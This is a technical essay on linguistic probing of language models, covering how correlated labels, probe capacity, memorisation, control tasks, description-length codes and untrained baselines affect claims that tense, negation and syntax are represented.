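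Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the grammar's sentences are much simpler and more uniform than ordinary text. The study also covers only four properties, none of them negation, in two small models. No published frozen-probe matrix appears to cover both negation and tense on natural text, so transfer between unrelated linguistic properties is less well documented than the explanations for it.

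The closest counterpart is a study of tense and aspect, *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025). Aspect is the difference between "she drives", "she is driving" and "she has driven", and English can combine each aspect with each tense. The study trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B using 1,543 labelled sentences, some from an annotated newspaper corpus and some written by GPT-4o. The probes identified tense and aspect almost perfectly in a separate test set.

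Klerings and colleagues compared the directions for tense and aspect but didn't score the tense probe on aspect. Across all pairs of tense and aspect contrasts, the average cosine was 0.045 in the Llama model and 0.118 in the Qwen model, which they read as near-independence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that such evidence is weak, because random directions would be almost perpendicular too. In the Qwen model, which has 3,584 numbers per vector, the typical cosine between random directions is about 0.017, so the average of 0.118 is small but about seven times as large as for random directions.

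The steering results were again less clear-cut than the results for the directions. Klerings and colleagues added a tense or aspect direction while the model generated text, then fed that text back into the unmodified model and applied the probes. This avoids the problem with log-odds, because the probes classify text that the model produced. On average, steering succeeded in fewer than half of the cases, where success meant changing the intended property, leaving the other unchanged and producing intact text.

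That figure overstates the side effects because it also counts the cases where steering failed altogether. In the hardest setting, steering aspect worked only 18% of the time. Still, Klerings and colleagues conclude that steering one property often influences the other. In one of their examples, the Llama model was supposed to repeat "He has thought about this", but steering towards the past introduced a negation and produced "He had not thought about anything else". A single example can't show that tense and negation are linked in the model, but a matrix including negation would help to investigate this kind of side effect.

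Probes can detect negation, so that doesn't explain the lack of such a matrix. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), probes on the middle layers distinguished negated from affirmative sentences perfectly. Negation is harder to detect in longer passages. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) tested 17 concepts on real passages, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Probes stayed near chance on one of these concepts, the density of negation, for which the negative examples were the same passages with the negations removed or replaced. Testing those probes on other properties would make little sense.

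Strong transfer occurs between properties with related meanings, such as emotion and sentiment. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed a single direction from nine short stories, each evoking a different emotion, and used it unchanged to separate positive from negative film reviews. Its AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.837 for a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled examples. Tense and negation are less obviously related in meaning, so a score of 0.83 between them would be much more surprising.

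## Can correlated labels produce transfer by themselves?

Yes, correlated labels can produce transfer by themselves. Mueller and colleagues got their clean matrix from sentences whose labels were unrelated by design, but in ordinary text many properties tend to occur together. If tense and negation are correlated in the test set, a tense probe can score higher on negation even if it reads only tense. Correlation in the training set can also raise the score, because the probe may learn to read negation as well.

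### Correlated test labels

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 sentences:

| | Negated | Affirmative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Present | 150 | 350 | 500 |

If we count "past" as a guess of "negated", a tense probe that makes no errors on tense is right about negation on the 350 past negated sentences and the 350 present affirmative ones. This gives it an accuracy of 70% and an AUROC of 0.70 on negation, even if the model does not represent negation at all.

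Comparing the score with a null distribution won't reveal the problem. Probes that guess at random would average 50% on this test set with a standard error of 1.6 points, so 70% is more than 12 standard errors above chance. Controls with shuffled labels or random directions only help rule out luck, which doesn't explain this score.

Most probes make some mistakes, so we need a more general formula. Let a be the probe's accuracy on tense, and let q be the label agreement, the share of test sentences on which the two labels coincide (0.7 in the table). The probe is right about negation in two cases: when it is right about tense and the labels coincide, and when it is wrong about tense and the labels differ. If its errors are equally common in both groups of sentences,

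accuracy on negation = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

With a = 0.95 and q = 0.7, this gives 0.665 + 0.015 = 68%. By the same formula, the probe's margin above 50% on negation is 2q − 1 times its margin on tense, or 0.4 × 45 = 18 points here. At q = 0.5 the margin is zero, however accurate the probe is on tense. When q is below 0.5, the score falls below chance. For example, an agreement of 0.3 gives 32%.

The score on negation depends on where the tense probe makes its errors. A probe with 95% accuracy makes 50 errors on 1,000 sentences. If all 50 fall on sentences where the labels differ, each one is a correct answer about negation, and the score is 75%. If they all fall on sentences where the labels coincide, the score is 65%. A score clearly above 68% would therefore mean that the probe makes a disproportionate share of its tense errors where the labels differ, as we'd expect if it also responds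 to negation.

We can check for this more directly by scoring the probe within each tense. A perfect tense probe outputs "past" for all 500 past sentences, so its output doesn't distinguish the negated ones from the affirmative ones, and its AUROC on negation within the past tense is 0.5. Accuracy would be misleading here, because counting every "past" as "negated" is still correct for 350 of the 500 sentences, or 70%.

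Averaging over the two tenses can also hide an effect. Suppose a tense probe responds more strongly to "did" than to the ending "-ed", and more strongly to "does" than to "-s". Negated sentences will then get more extreme scores than affirmative ones, higher in the past tense and lower in the present. The AUROC on negation might be 0.8 within the past and 0.2 within the present, which averages to 0.5. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) avoids this by taking the AUROC's distance from 0.5 within each level before averaging. These distances are never negative, so sampling noise alone produces a positive average, and the null distribution therefore has to use the same measure.

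### Where the correlations come from

Some correlations reflect what people write about. In the Amazon reviews that Klein used, 64% of negative reviews contained a negation word, compared with 30% of positive ones. With equal numbers of negative and positive reviews, the label agreement between negative sentiment and negation is 67%, so a perfect sentiment probe would score 67% on negation. Agreement is much higher in a collection of biographies from the same study, where 85% of the surgeons were men and 91% of the nurses were women. A probe that detects only occupation would predict gender correctly 88% of the time.

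Grammar creates correlations too. Negating "The editor answered" gives "The editor did not answer", which adds a form of "do" and drops the verb's ending. In simple statements like these, "did" appears only if the sentence is both past and negated, except when it adds emphasis, as in "The editor did answer". Each negated sentence also has an auxiliary verb and is two words longer than its affirmative version. Passive sentences such as "The question was answered" have an auxiliary as well, so a passive-voice probe that relies on auxiliaries could transfer to negation.

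The way researchers collect sentences adds further correlations. Novels mostly use the past tense and instruction manuals the present, so in a dataset that mixes them, tense correlates with everything else that distinguishes the two genres. Templates can have the same effect on a smaller scale, for example if most past-tense templates contain "never".

A probe can also predict a property from individual words. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that many words occur almost exclusively in one grammatical category. A probe for nouns and verbs may therefore mostly recognise words, in which case its accuracy would be weak evidence that the model represents the categories themselves.

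### Correlated training labels

A tense probe can rely partly on negation even when tense alone is enough to classify every training sentence correctly. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this for the maximum-margin probe, the linear probe whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights converges to this probe if a linear boundary can separate the classes and training continues long enough.

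Applied to tense and negation, the lemma makes three main assumptions:

- The representation consists of separate tense features and negation features, and the model stays fixed.
- The tense features alone separate past from present perfectly, with a linear boundary.
- Take the best probe that uses only the tense features, and look at the training sentences closest to its boundary. On these sentences, the negation features also separate past from present.

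The maximum-margin probe on the full representation therefore gives some weight to negation. Only the third assumption involves a correlation, and that correlation needs to hold only for the sentences nearest the boundary.

The proof starts from the tense-only probe and tilts its direction by a small angle δ towards negation, keeping its length the same. The tense part of every score is multiplied by cos δ, a relative loss of about δ²/2. The negation part grows in proportion to sin δ, which is about δ. For a small angle the gain exceeds the loss (at δ = 0.1, the gain factor is about 0.1 and the loss factor about 0.005), so all the sentences nearest the boundary move away from it. Other sentences may move closer, but they started farther out, so a small enough tilt keeps them outside the original margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin, so the tense-only probe was not the maximum-margin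 probe.

In a small example, each sentence is a pair of numbers, the first for tense and the second for negation. Most past sentences are negated, at (1, 1), and most present ones are affirmative, at (−1, −1). The exceptions are affirmative past sentences at (2, −1) and negated present ones at (−2, 1), which mark tense more strongly, perhaps because they also contain "yesterday" or "now". A probe that uses only tense has a margin of 1. The probe with the largest margin puts half as much weight on negation as on tense, which tilts it by 27 degrees and raises the margin to 1.34.

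Both probes classify tense perfectly. But suppose we test the tilted one on sentences where tense always has strength 1 and is unrelated to negation. Its scores for the four kinds of sentence are then in the proportions 3, 1, −1 and −3, and its AUROC on negation is 0.75. The mass-mean probe in the first toy case had the same scores because the model's directions for tense and negation were 60 degrees apart. Here they are at right angles, and the transfer comes entirely from the training data. We can't tell the two cases apart from the transfer score alone.

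If even one exception had ordinary tense strength, at (1, −1), it would lie on the tense-only probe's margin. The third assumption would then fail, and the tense-only probe would be best. Kumar and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary as well as sufficient if the property has one feature.

In practice, a few exceptions of this kind are often not enough. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, so training balances this penalty against the probe's average fit to the data, which a few exceptions hardly affect. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that the penalty for relying on a direction is inversely proportional to the variance of the data along it. If negation shifts the representations much more than tense does, a tense probe can therefore use negation as extra evidence with little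 added penalty.

### How much probes absorb

Klein measured this in the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein trained sentiment probes on Amazon reviews in which sentiment agreed with a second property 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, then edited test reviews to change only the second property. Klein recorded the resulting change in the probe's score as a share of the gap between the average scores for negative and positive reviews.

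One of the second properties was use of the first person, as in "I would recommend" instead of "Would recommend". In natural reviews, this is almost unrelated to sentiment, appearing in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones. But at 90% agreement in training, changing it moved the median probe's score by 12% to 17% of the gap, compared with only 5% to 6% for negation. At 50% agreement, the net shift for the most accurate probes was at most 8% in either direction for both properties.

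Moderate correlations harmed the probes much less than strong ones did. In the Qwen model, the first-person shift for the most accurate probes was 2% to 8% at 70% agreement and 11% to 25% at 90%. Similarly, in the correlation sweep by Mueller and colleagues, probes were little affected until the correlation became strong.

The effects were largest in restaurant reviews, where the probes were meant to predict the service rating and the second property was the food rating. At 90% agreement between the two ratings, rewriting only the comments about food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap in the Qwen model. All of these probes were statistically tied for the best AUROC on service, so their performance on service did not reveal that they were also sensitive to food.

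It is more informative to score a probe only on examples where the two labels disagree. The most accurate service probes in the Qwen model had an AUROC of about 0.96 on data like their training data. On reviews that praised the service and criticised the food, or the reverse, their AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.69. Kumar and colleagues use a similar test, dividing a probe's accuracy on examples where the labels disagree by that of a probe trained with the second property held constant. This corrects for the possibility that such examples are harder.

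A probe can detect a property well without seeing any examples of it in training. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this for 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50, an image classifier. For "horse", they trained an ordinary probe and collected images without horses that it mistook for horses. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without horses. Averaged over all objects, the second probes detected the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

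The ordinary probes evidently rely a lot on things that accompany the object, such as roads in the case of cars. The two probes for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for sink and toilet, two objects that share a setting. I put less weight on the cosine than on the accuracy, because the false positives are by definition images that score high on the first probe, so some similarity between the two directions is built in. Some false positives may also resemble the object itself, as a cow resembles a horse, in which case the second probe has learned more than background.

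### Word meaning in probes for syntax

Meaning and syntax are correlated in a similar way. Verbs tend to occur with subjects and objects that make sense with them, so a probe for sentence structure can get some of its answers from which words fit together in meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with nonsense words. They took the test sentences of an English corpus annotated for grammatical structure and replaced as many words as they could with invented ones that had the same part of speech and endings. One result began "I povicated your briticists very much". The replacements kept the grammatical structure of each sentence but removed most of its meaning.

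They trained probes on normal sentences, using representations from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on both versions. One type of probe predicts which pairs of words are directly linked in the sentence's structure. On the nonsense sentences, the share of links it found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. The probe still did better than every baseline, and for BERT it beat a baseline built from context-free word vectors by 20.4 points.

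A second type of probe estimates how many links separate two words and is scored by the correlation between estimated and true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that uses only sentence length shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly less than the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

So the probes depended partly on meaning, but what this implies about the models is less clear. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell note that the drop may be a weakness of the probes, which were trained only on normal sentences. Invented words are also unfamiliar to the models, so the representations may have been worse. Telling these explanations apart would require probes trained on nonsense sentences, and the researchers did not have enough invented words to train them.

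### What happens when researchers remove a tilted direction

A probe that also picks up a second property causes problems for methods that remove the probe's direction from the representations. The tilted tense probe from the toy example has the direction (2, 1). With tense at strength 1, removing this direction changes the negation feature from 1 in every negated sentence to 0.4 in past negated sentences and 1.2 in present negated ones. The removal was meant to remove tense, but it makes a negation readout that used to ignore tense depend on it.

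Kumar and colleagues tested a method that repeats this step many times, training a new probe after each removal. Their main example was MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first. Words such as "nobody" and "never" are more common in contradictions, so they treated negation as the property to remove. They also used two Twitter datasets and an artificial one in which sentences containing number words were longer.

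For each dataset, they first trained a task classifier on examples where the unwanted property was constant, so the classifier could not have learned to use that property. Removing the property should therefore have left its accuracy unchanged, but accuracy on MultiNLI dropped to chance at every label agreement above 0.5, and on the Twitter datasets it fell below 60%. On the artificial data, accuracy eventually reached 50% even when the labels were unrelated, because enough rounds of removal destroy everything in the representation. Accuracy fell faster when label agreement was higher.

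Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. On the artificial data with a label agreement of 0.8, accuracy began to drop at round 27. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before the removal started.

This matters for any experiment that removes one property and treats lower accuracy on another as evidence that the model uses the first property or represents the two together. Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing relies on this inference. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it can lead to the false conclusion that a model uses a property, since even classifiers that ignored the property got worse after it was removed. If removing a tense direction makes a negation probe less accurate, then before concluding that the two share a representation, we'd need to know that the tense probe wasn't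 trained on data where tense and negation labels were correlated.

### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to use equal numbers of every combination of labels in both the training and test sets. For the 1,000 sentences above, that means keeping 150 of each kind, or 600 in total. A perfect tense probe then scores 50% on negation. Balancing gets harder with more properties, since ten two-way properties have 1,024 combinations, and some may hardly occur in real text.

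Using equal numbers of examples also balances only the properties that researchers have labelled. In a balanced set of "answered", "did not answer", "answers" and "does not answer", negation still coincides perfectly with the presence of an auxiliary. Using "had answered", "had not answered", "has answered" and "has not answered" solves this, because negated and affirmative sentences differ only in "not". But tense is then marked only by "had" versus "has", so the result may not carry over to ordinary past-tense verbs.

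Scoring the probe within each level of the first property works on natural text and uses every sentence. However, it corrects only for correlated labels in the test set, so any remaining transfer could still come from correlated labels in the training set.

Minimal pairs show how much a probe's score changes when only one property does. For example, a researcher can compare a tense probe's scores on "The editor had answered" and "The editor had not answered". Changing only one property is hard. For instance, replacing "not good" with "bad" can also make an opinion stronger. Klein had a language model make the edits, and two other language models judged that 12% to 22% of the negation edits that had passed the study's filters were faulty, for example because they changed the opinion or a fact. Klein also swapped in synonyms to measure how much a score moves when neither property changes.

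Another limit, which Kumar and colleagues point out, is that edited pairs help only with the aspects of a property they capture. For example, pairs that all use "not" provide no information about "never" or "nobody".

Unlike all of these methods, whitening requires neither labels for the second property nor a way to edit it. It rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, which removes the probe's bias toward high-variance features. Holstege and colleagues found that it helped a lot in image tasks. In one task, which was to identify bird types that were correlated with the background, it raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 points. I wouldn't rely on it for linguistic properties, because it made no significant difference for negation words in MultiNLI. That may be because these words don't lie along high-variance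 directions or because the task really requires them.

Shen and colleagues control for correlated properties statistically, by running the probe in reverse. They predict the representation from a list of known properties, leave out one property at a time, and measure how much worse the prediction gets. If grammatical category only seemed present because it correlates with word identity, leaving out category should not make the prediction worse. They find that syntactic and lexical features each contribute information the other does not. However, the method can only account for properties on the list, and it doesn't show whether a frozen probe for one property would transfer to another.

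### Could balancing hide a real link?

One could object that balancing the data might hide the shared representation researchers are looking for. If past-tense sentences are negated more often in a model's training text, the model may have learned to represent tense and negation together.

I don't think balancing the labels would remove most of the transfer that comes from overlapping directions. Balancing changes which sentences researchers use, but the model stays the same. If its directions for tense and negation are 60 degrees apart, they are 60 degrees apart in a balanced dataset too, and a mass-mean probe will still transfer. In Klein's restaurant reviews, for example, the directions for service and food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, and some of the most accurate probes in the Qwen model still responded to food after balanced training, by up to 28% of the gap. Logistic regression can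 hide such an overlap by learning a direction that tilts away from it, so it makes sense to train a mass-mean probe as well.

Klein's results are also evidence against treating a probe's reliance on a second property as a sign of what the model learned from text. Negation correlates with negative sentiment in real reviews and the first person does not, yet the probes relied on the first person at least as much as on negation.

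The objection is stronger for links that depend on context. A model might use the past tense as weak evidence that a negation is coming, which would matter most before the text shows whether the sentence is negated. Sentences with an explicit "not" would hardly reveal this. A researcher could train a tense probe on balanced sentences, test it on negation in natural ones, and compare its score with the label-agreement formula. If the formula predicts 68% and the probe scores 73%, correlated tense and negation labels don't explain the extra 5 points. Those points could come from the model or from an unbalanced third property, such as sentence length.

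## Can a powerful probe produce transfer without any real encoding?

A powerful probe can produce refitted transfer largely through its own learning, because it trains on the second property's labels. Suppose a researcher picks the 100 units that matter most to a tense probe and trains a new probe for negation on them. Representations carry a lot of information about the whole sentence, so 100 random units might work almost as well. The score is evidence of sharing only if it is higher than the same kind of probe gets on random sets of 100 units.

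A frozen probe never trains on the negation labels, so what it has memorised about tense doesn't by itself help with negation. Transfer requires some link between the two properties, such as correlated labels, words that are informative about both, or overlapping directions.

Capacity still matters indirectly, because a higher-capacity probe can pick up more weak correlates of tense. Suppose the tense and negation labels are balanced and unrelated, and each sentence has 25 minor features, such as its length or whether it contains an adverb. Each feature agrees with each label 52.5% of the time, and the features are otherwise independent. A probe that uses one feature is right about negation 52.5% of the time. A probe that takes a majority vote is right 60% of the time with all 25 features, and 69% of the time with 100 such features. A researcher who checked the features one by one might not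 notice any of them.

A nearly perfect tense probe would still score close to 50% on negation, as in the clean matrix of Mueller and colleagues. The vote scores higher on negation only because it makes many errors on tense.

Hewitt and Liang found a possible example when they compared the errors of linear and multilayer probes for part of speech. The multilayer probes often labelled singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the multilayer probes could combine signs of a plural with signs of a name, and so make a distinction that the model may not represent.

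### How many labellings can a linear probe fit?

Linear probes have a lot of capacity too. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, studied which labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can separate, and proved a formula for their number in 1965. For p points in d dimensions and a boundary through the origin, the number is

C(p, d) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose d−1)]

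The proof, which *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines, adds one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first p points that some boundary can produce. Usually, every such boundary puts the new point on the same side, so its label is fixed. But if one of these boundaries passes exactly through the new point, a tiny rotation can put the point on either side, and both labels are possible. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(p, d−1) labellings. Therefore

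C(p+1, d) = C(p, d) + C(p, d−1)

In a plane, this gives 2 labellings for one point, 4 for two, 6 for three and 8 for four. Four points have 16 possible labellings, so a line through the origin can produce exactly half of them. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can produce every labelling of up to d points and half of all labellings of 2d points.

The formula requires the points to be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. For representations with 768 numbers, as in RoBERTa-base, it gives these shares:

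| Training sentences | Share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly |
| --- | --- |
| 768 | 100% |
| 1,400 | 99.99% |
| 1,500 | 82% |
| 1,536 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 5% |
| 1,700 | less than 0.01% |

An adjustable threshold effectively gives a probe one more dimension, which hardly changes these numbers. A tense probe trained on 1,000 sentences could therefore reach 100% accuracy on them even if we had assigned the labels by coin toss. It would average 50% on new sentences with coin-toss labels, so only scores on held-out sentences are evidence about the representation.

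This matters more for larger models because their vectors are longer. Qwen-2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers per vector, so a linear probe can fit half of all possible two-class labellings of 7,168 sentences. Klerings and colleagues trained their tense and aspect probes for that model on 1,543 sentences, few enough for a linear probe to fit any labelling. The probes' near-perfect scores are informative because they come from a separate test set.

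A mass-mean probe still needs to be tested on held-out sentences. Suppose we train one on 1,543 sentences with random labels. Each training sentence pulls the average of its own class slightly towards itself. If the representations varied equally in all 3,584 directions, this pull alone would give the probe an accuracy of about 94% on its training sentences. If they varied equally in only 20 directions, the accuracy would be about 55%.

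Cover's formula also depends on the number of dimensions the data occupy. According to *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020), it still holds for points in a smaller subspace if d is the dimension of that subspace. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes more generally that fewer labellings are separable if the points are not in general position. Real representations usually vary a little in every direction, so the full count may apply in principle. But a probe would need very large weights to use these small variations, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages that.

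### Control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out sentences doesn't rule out memorisation if the same words occur in the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can gain from memorising words. The two researchers used ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of context-free word vectors (layer 0) and two contextual layers above it. The real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in newspaper text.

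The control task assigns each distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same tag frequencies as in the real data. The word keeps that tag in every context, so "run" might always count as an adjective. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on the same vectors for the control task. Since the random tags follow no rule, a probe can predict them in new sentences only by recognising words it saw in training.

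These are the results for the first contextual layer, in percent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probes gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the random one. Even the linear probe memorised most of the random tags. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting, did not make the multilayer part-of-speech probes more selective.

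On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on random ones. A simpler probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%, making it more selective but less accurate. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some syntactic information may require a multilayer probe, so researchers can't always choose the most selective probe.

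Selectivity also depends on the representation, because a probe memorises more easily when word identity is easy to decode. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, trained linear probes on multilingual BERT for grammatical features in seven languages. Selectivity tended to rise from the lower to the higher layers, where word identity is probably harder to decode. A difference in selectivity between two layers therefore doesn't only reflect how well they represent grammar.

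For refitted transfer, a researcher could run a control task on the same units or directions that the experiment kept. If a probe on the tense units can learn random labels nearly as well as negation, its negation score is weak evidence that those units encode negation.

### Description length

Researchers who use control tasks still have to choose a probe size. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that reflects both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. For example, one person might want to send another the tense labels of 1,000 sentences in as few bits as possible, when both already have the sentences' representations. If both also have a probe that gives the true label a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for that label. Without a probe, each label takes 1 bit if past and present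 are equally likely. A good probe shortens the message, but the receiver also needs the probe, and Voita and Titov measure the extra bits this requires in two ways.

In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks and encodes the first block without a probe. Before each later block, the sender and receiver train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and they use it to encode and decode that block. Suppose the first 100 labels take 100 bits, and the resulting probe gives the true label a probability of 0.95 from then on. The other 900 labels take 0.074 bits each, for a total of 167 bits. A second probe might give the true label a probability of only 0.6 until it has been trained on 500 labels, and 0.95 afterwards. It ends up as good as the first probe, but its total is 432 bits.

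In the variational code, the sender transmits the probe's weights as well. The total length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

where α is a distribution over the weights that both people agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the average E is over weights drawn from β. The KL term measures how far β has moved from α, in bits. A weight that needs a precise value costs many bits, and one that could take almost any value costs few. The second term is the cost of the labels.

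Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a two-layer probe:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

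Training with the variational code also removes unnecessary units. At layer 1, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 of them for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones. The representations evidently have a structure that makes the real tags easy to learn.

### Untrained encoders and memorisable test items

Another way to judge a probe is to run it on a network with random, untrained weights. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for part of speech reached 96.3% on such a network (built on ELMo's trained word vectors), compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second contextual layer. Accuracy therefore shows almost no benefit from training that layer, but selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe depended more on word identity in the untrained one.

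Description length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger collection of texts, Voita and Titov found a part-of-speech accuracy of 97.8% for ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the word vectors. The online code was 192 kbits for the trained network and 294 kbits for the random one. There was at least one exception. For deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code for the second layer was slightly shorter with random weights (54.3 against 56.8 kbits), although the online code was shorter for the trained network.

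Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that the test data are largely to blame for the similar accuracies. They examined 17 datasets and counted the test items that also occur in the training data with only one label, so that a probe could get them right by looking them up. In the newspaper text that Hewitt and Liang used, this was true of 97% of the words in the part-of-speech test. They removed these items and compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy:

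| Task, newspaper text | Probe | Trained BERT | Random BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | Linear | 83.3% | 24.8% |
| Part of speech | Multilayer | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| Are two words grammatically linked? | Linear | 64.5% | 63.1% |
| Are two words grammatically linked? | Multilayer | 86.7% | 80.1% |

For part of speech, the linear probe reveals a large gap between the trained and random networks that the multilayer probe had hidden. The multilayer probe raised the random network's score by 24 points and the trained network's by only 1, so its extra capacity mostly helped where the representation was poor. But for grammatical links, the linear probe hardly distinguished the two networks and the multilayer probe gave the trained one a lead of over 6 points, so no single probe is best for every property.

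Ray Choudhury and Kalra also doubt that description-length probes are necessary for datasets this large. In the standard approximation, the description length of a simple probe is about (k/2) log n, where k is the number of weights and n the number of examples. This length is the same for trained and random networks, so only the fit to the labels could differ. However, the approximation assumes that n is large compared with k, and it doesn't describe the multilayer probes that Voita and Titov used. Those probes had measured description lengths several times larger for random tags than for real ones.

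Removing memorisable items is simpler than computing a code length, but it leaves an unusual test set. In the newspaper text, only about 1,600 of 56,684 test words remain, all either new or ambiguous. The original finding that a random network does almost as well as BERT on ordinary text is still correct, but it reflects how rarely part of speech depends on context more than what BERT has learned.

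### Reading the neighbouring words

Researchers often give a probe the vector of a single word, assuming this prevents the probe from working out the answer from the rest of the sentence. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) tested this assumption by training small probes to predict the neighbouring words from one word's vector. The probes had one hidden layer of 64 units and chose among 8,282 words.

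The probe predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time in BERT's third layer. Its best result for the previous word was 51.2%, in the second layer. Accuracy fell to 24.2% for words two steps away and 14.7% for words three steps away. In layer 0, before BERT mixes in any context, accuracy was between 6% and 12% at every distance.

Kunz and Kuhlmann propose a context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. A negation probe on the vector of "answer" in "did not answer" might simply detect that the previous word is "not". A tense probe on the same vector might detect "did" two words earlier. Both probes would use real information, but neither would show that the model represents tense or negation as such. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that none of the usual baselines can reject this hypothesis. An untrained network, for example, also mixes in neighbouring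 words, but it may preserve them less well than BERT does.

They also found that limiting a probe's training data can favour the wrong layer. When probes had to name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's context-free layer beat its sixth layer with up to 1,024 training examples, and the sixth layer won only with more. With few examples, the probe seems to learn easy cases first, such as the link between "the" and its noun, and these are easiest to spot when the vector clearly identifies the word.

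This could also be a problem for the online code, which is shorter when the probe predicts early examples well. In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech data, the first 1,024 examples are only about 0.1% of the training set, so early performance has little effect on the total code length. On a dataset of 2,000 sentences, it could change the result of the comparison.

### Is a stronger probe better?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

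I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation R. No probe can have an average cross-entropy loss below H(T | R) on new data, so subtracting a probe's average loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information between T and R. A better probe gives a bound closer to the true value. In this framework, it makes no difference whether a probe has "learned the task" or found structure in the representation.

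They also object to selectivity. The best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means choosing a probe that is bad at memorising. But speakers memorise the words of their language too, and it isn't obvious why a probe shouldn't.

The argument is sound for the quantity they chose, but they also prove that if no two sentences produce the same vectors, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The vectors of a random network that keeps all sentences distinct would contain just as much, so perfect probes would teach us about the language and nothing about the model.

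Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which provides context-free word vectors. In English, the uncertainty about part of speech was 3.61 bits per word. A probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits and one on fastText to 0.39. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. That would be impossible with perfect probes, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. Even these strong probes therefore failed to extract everything, and the researchers conclude that future work should define how easy information is to extract.

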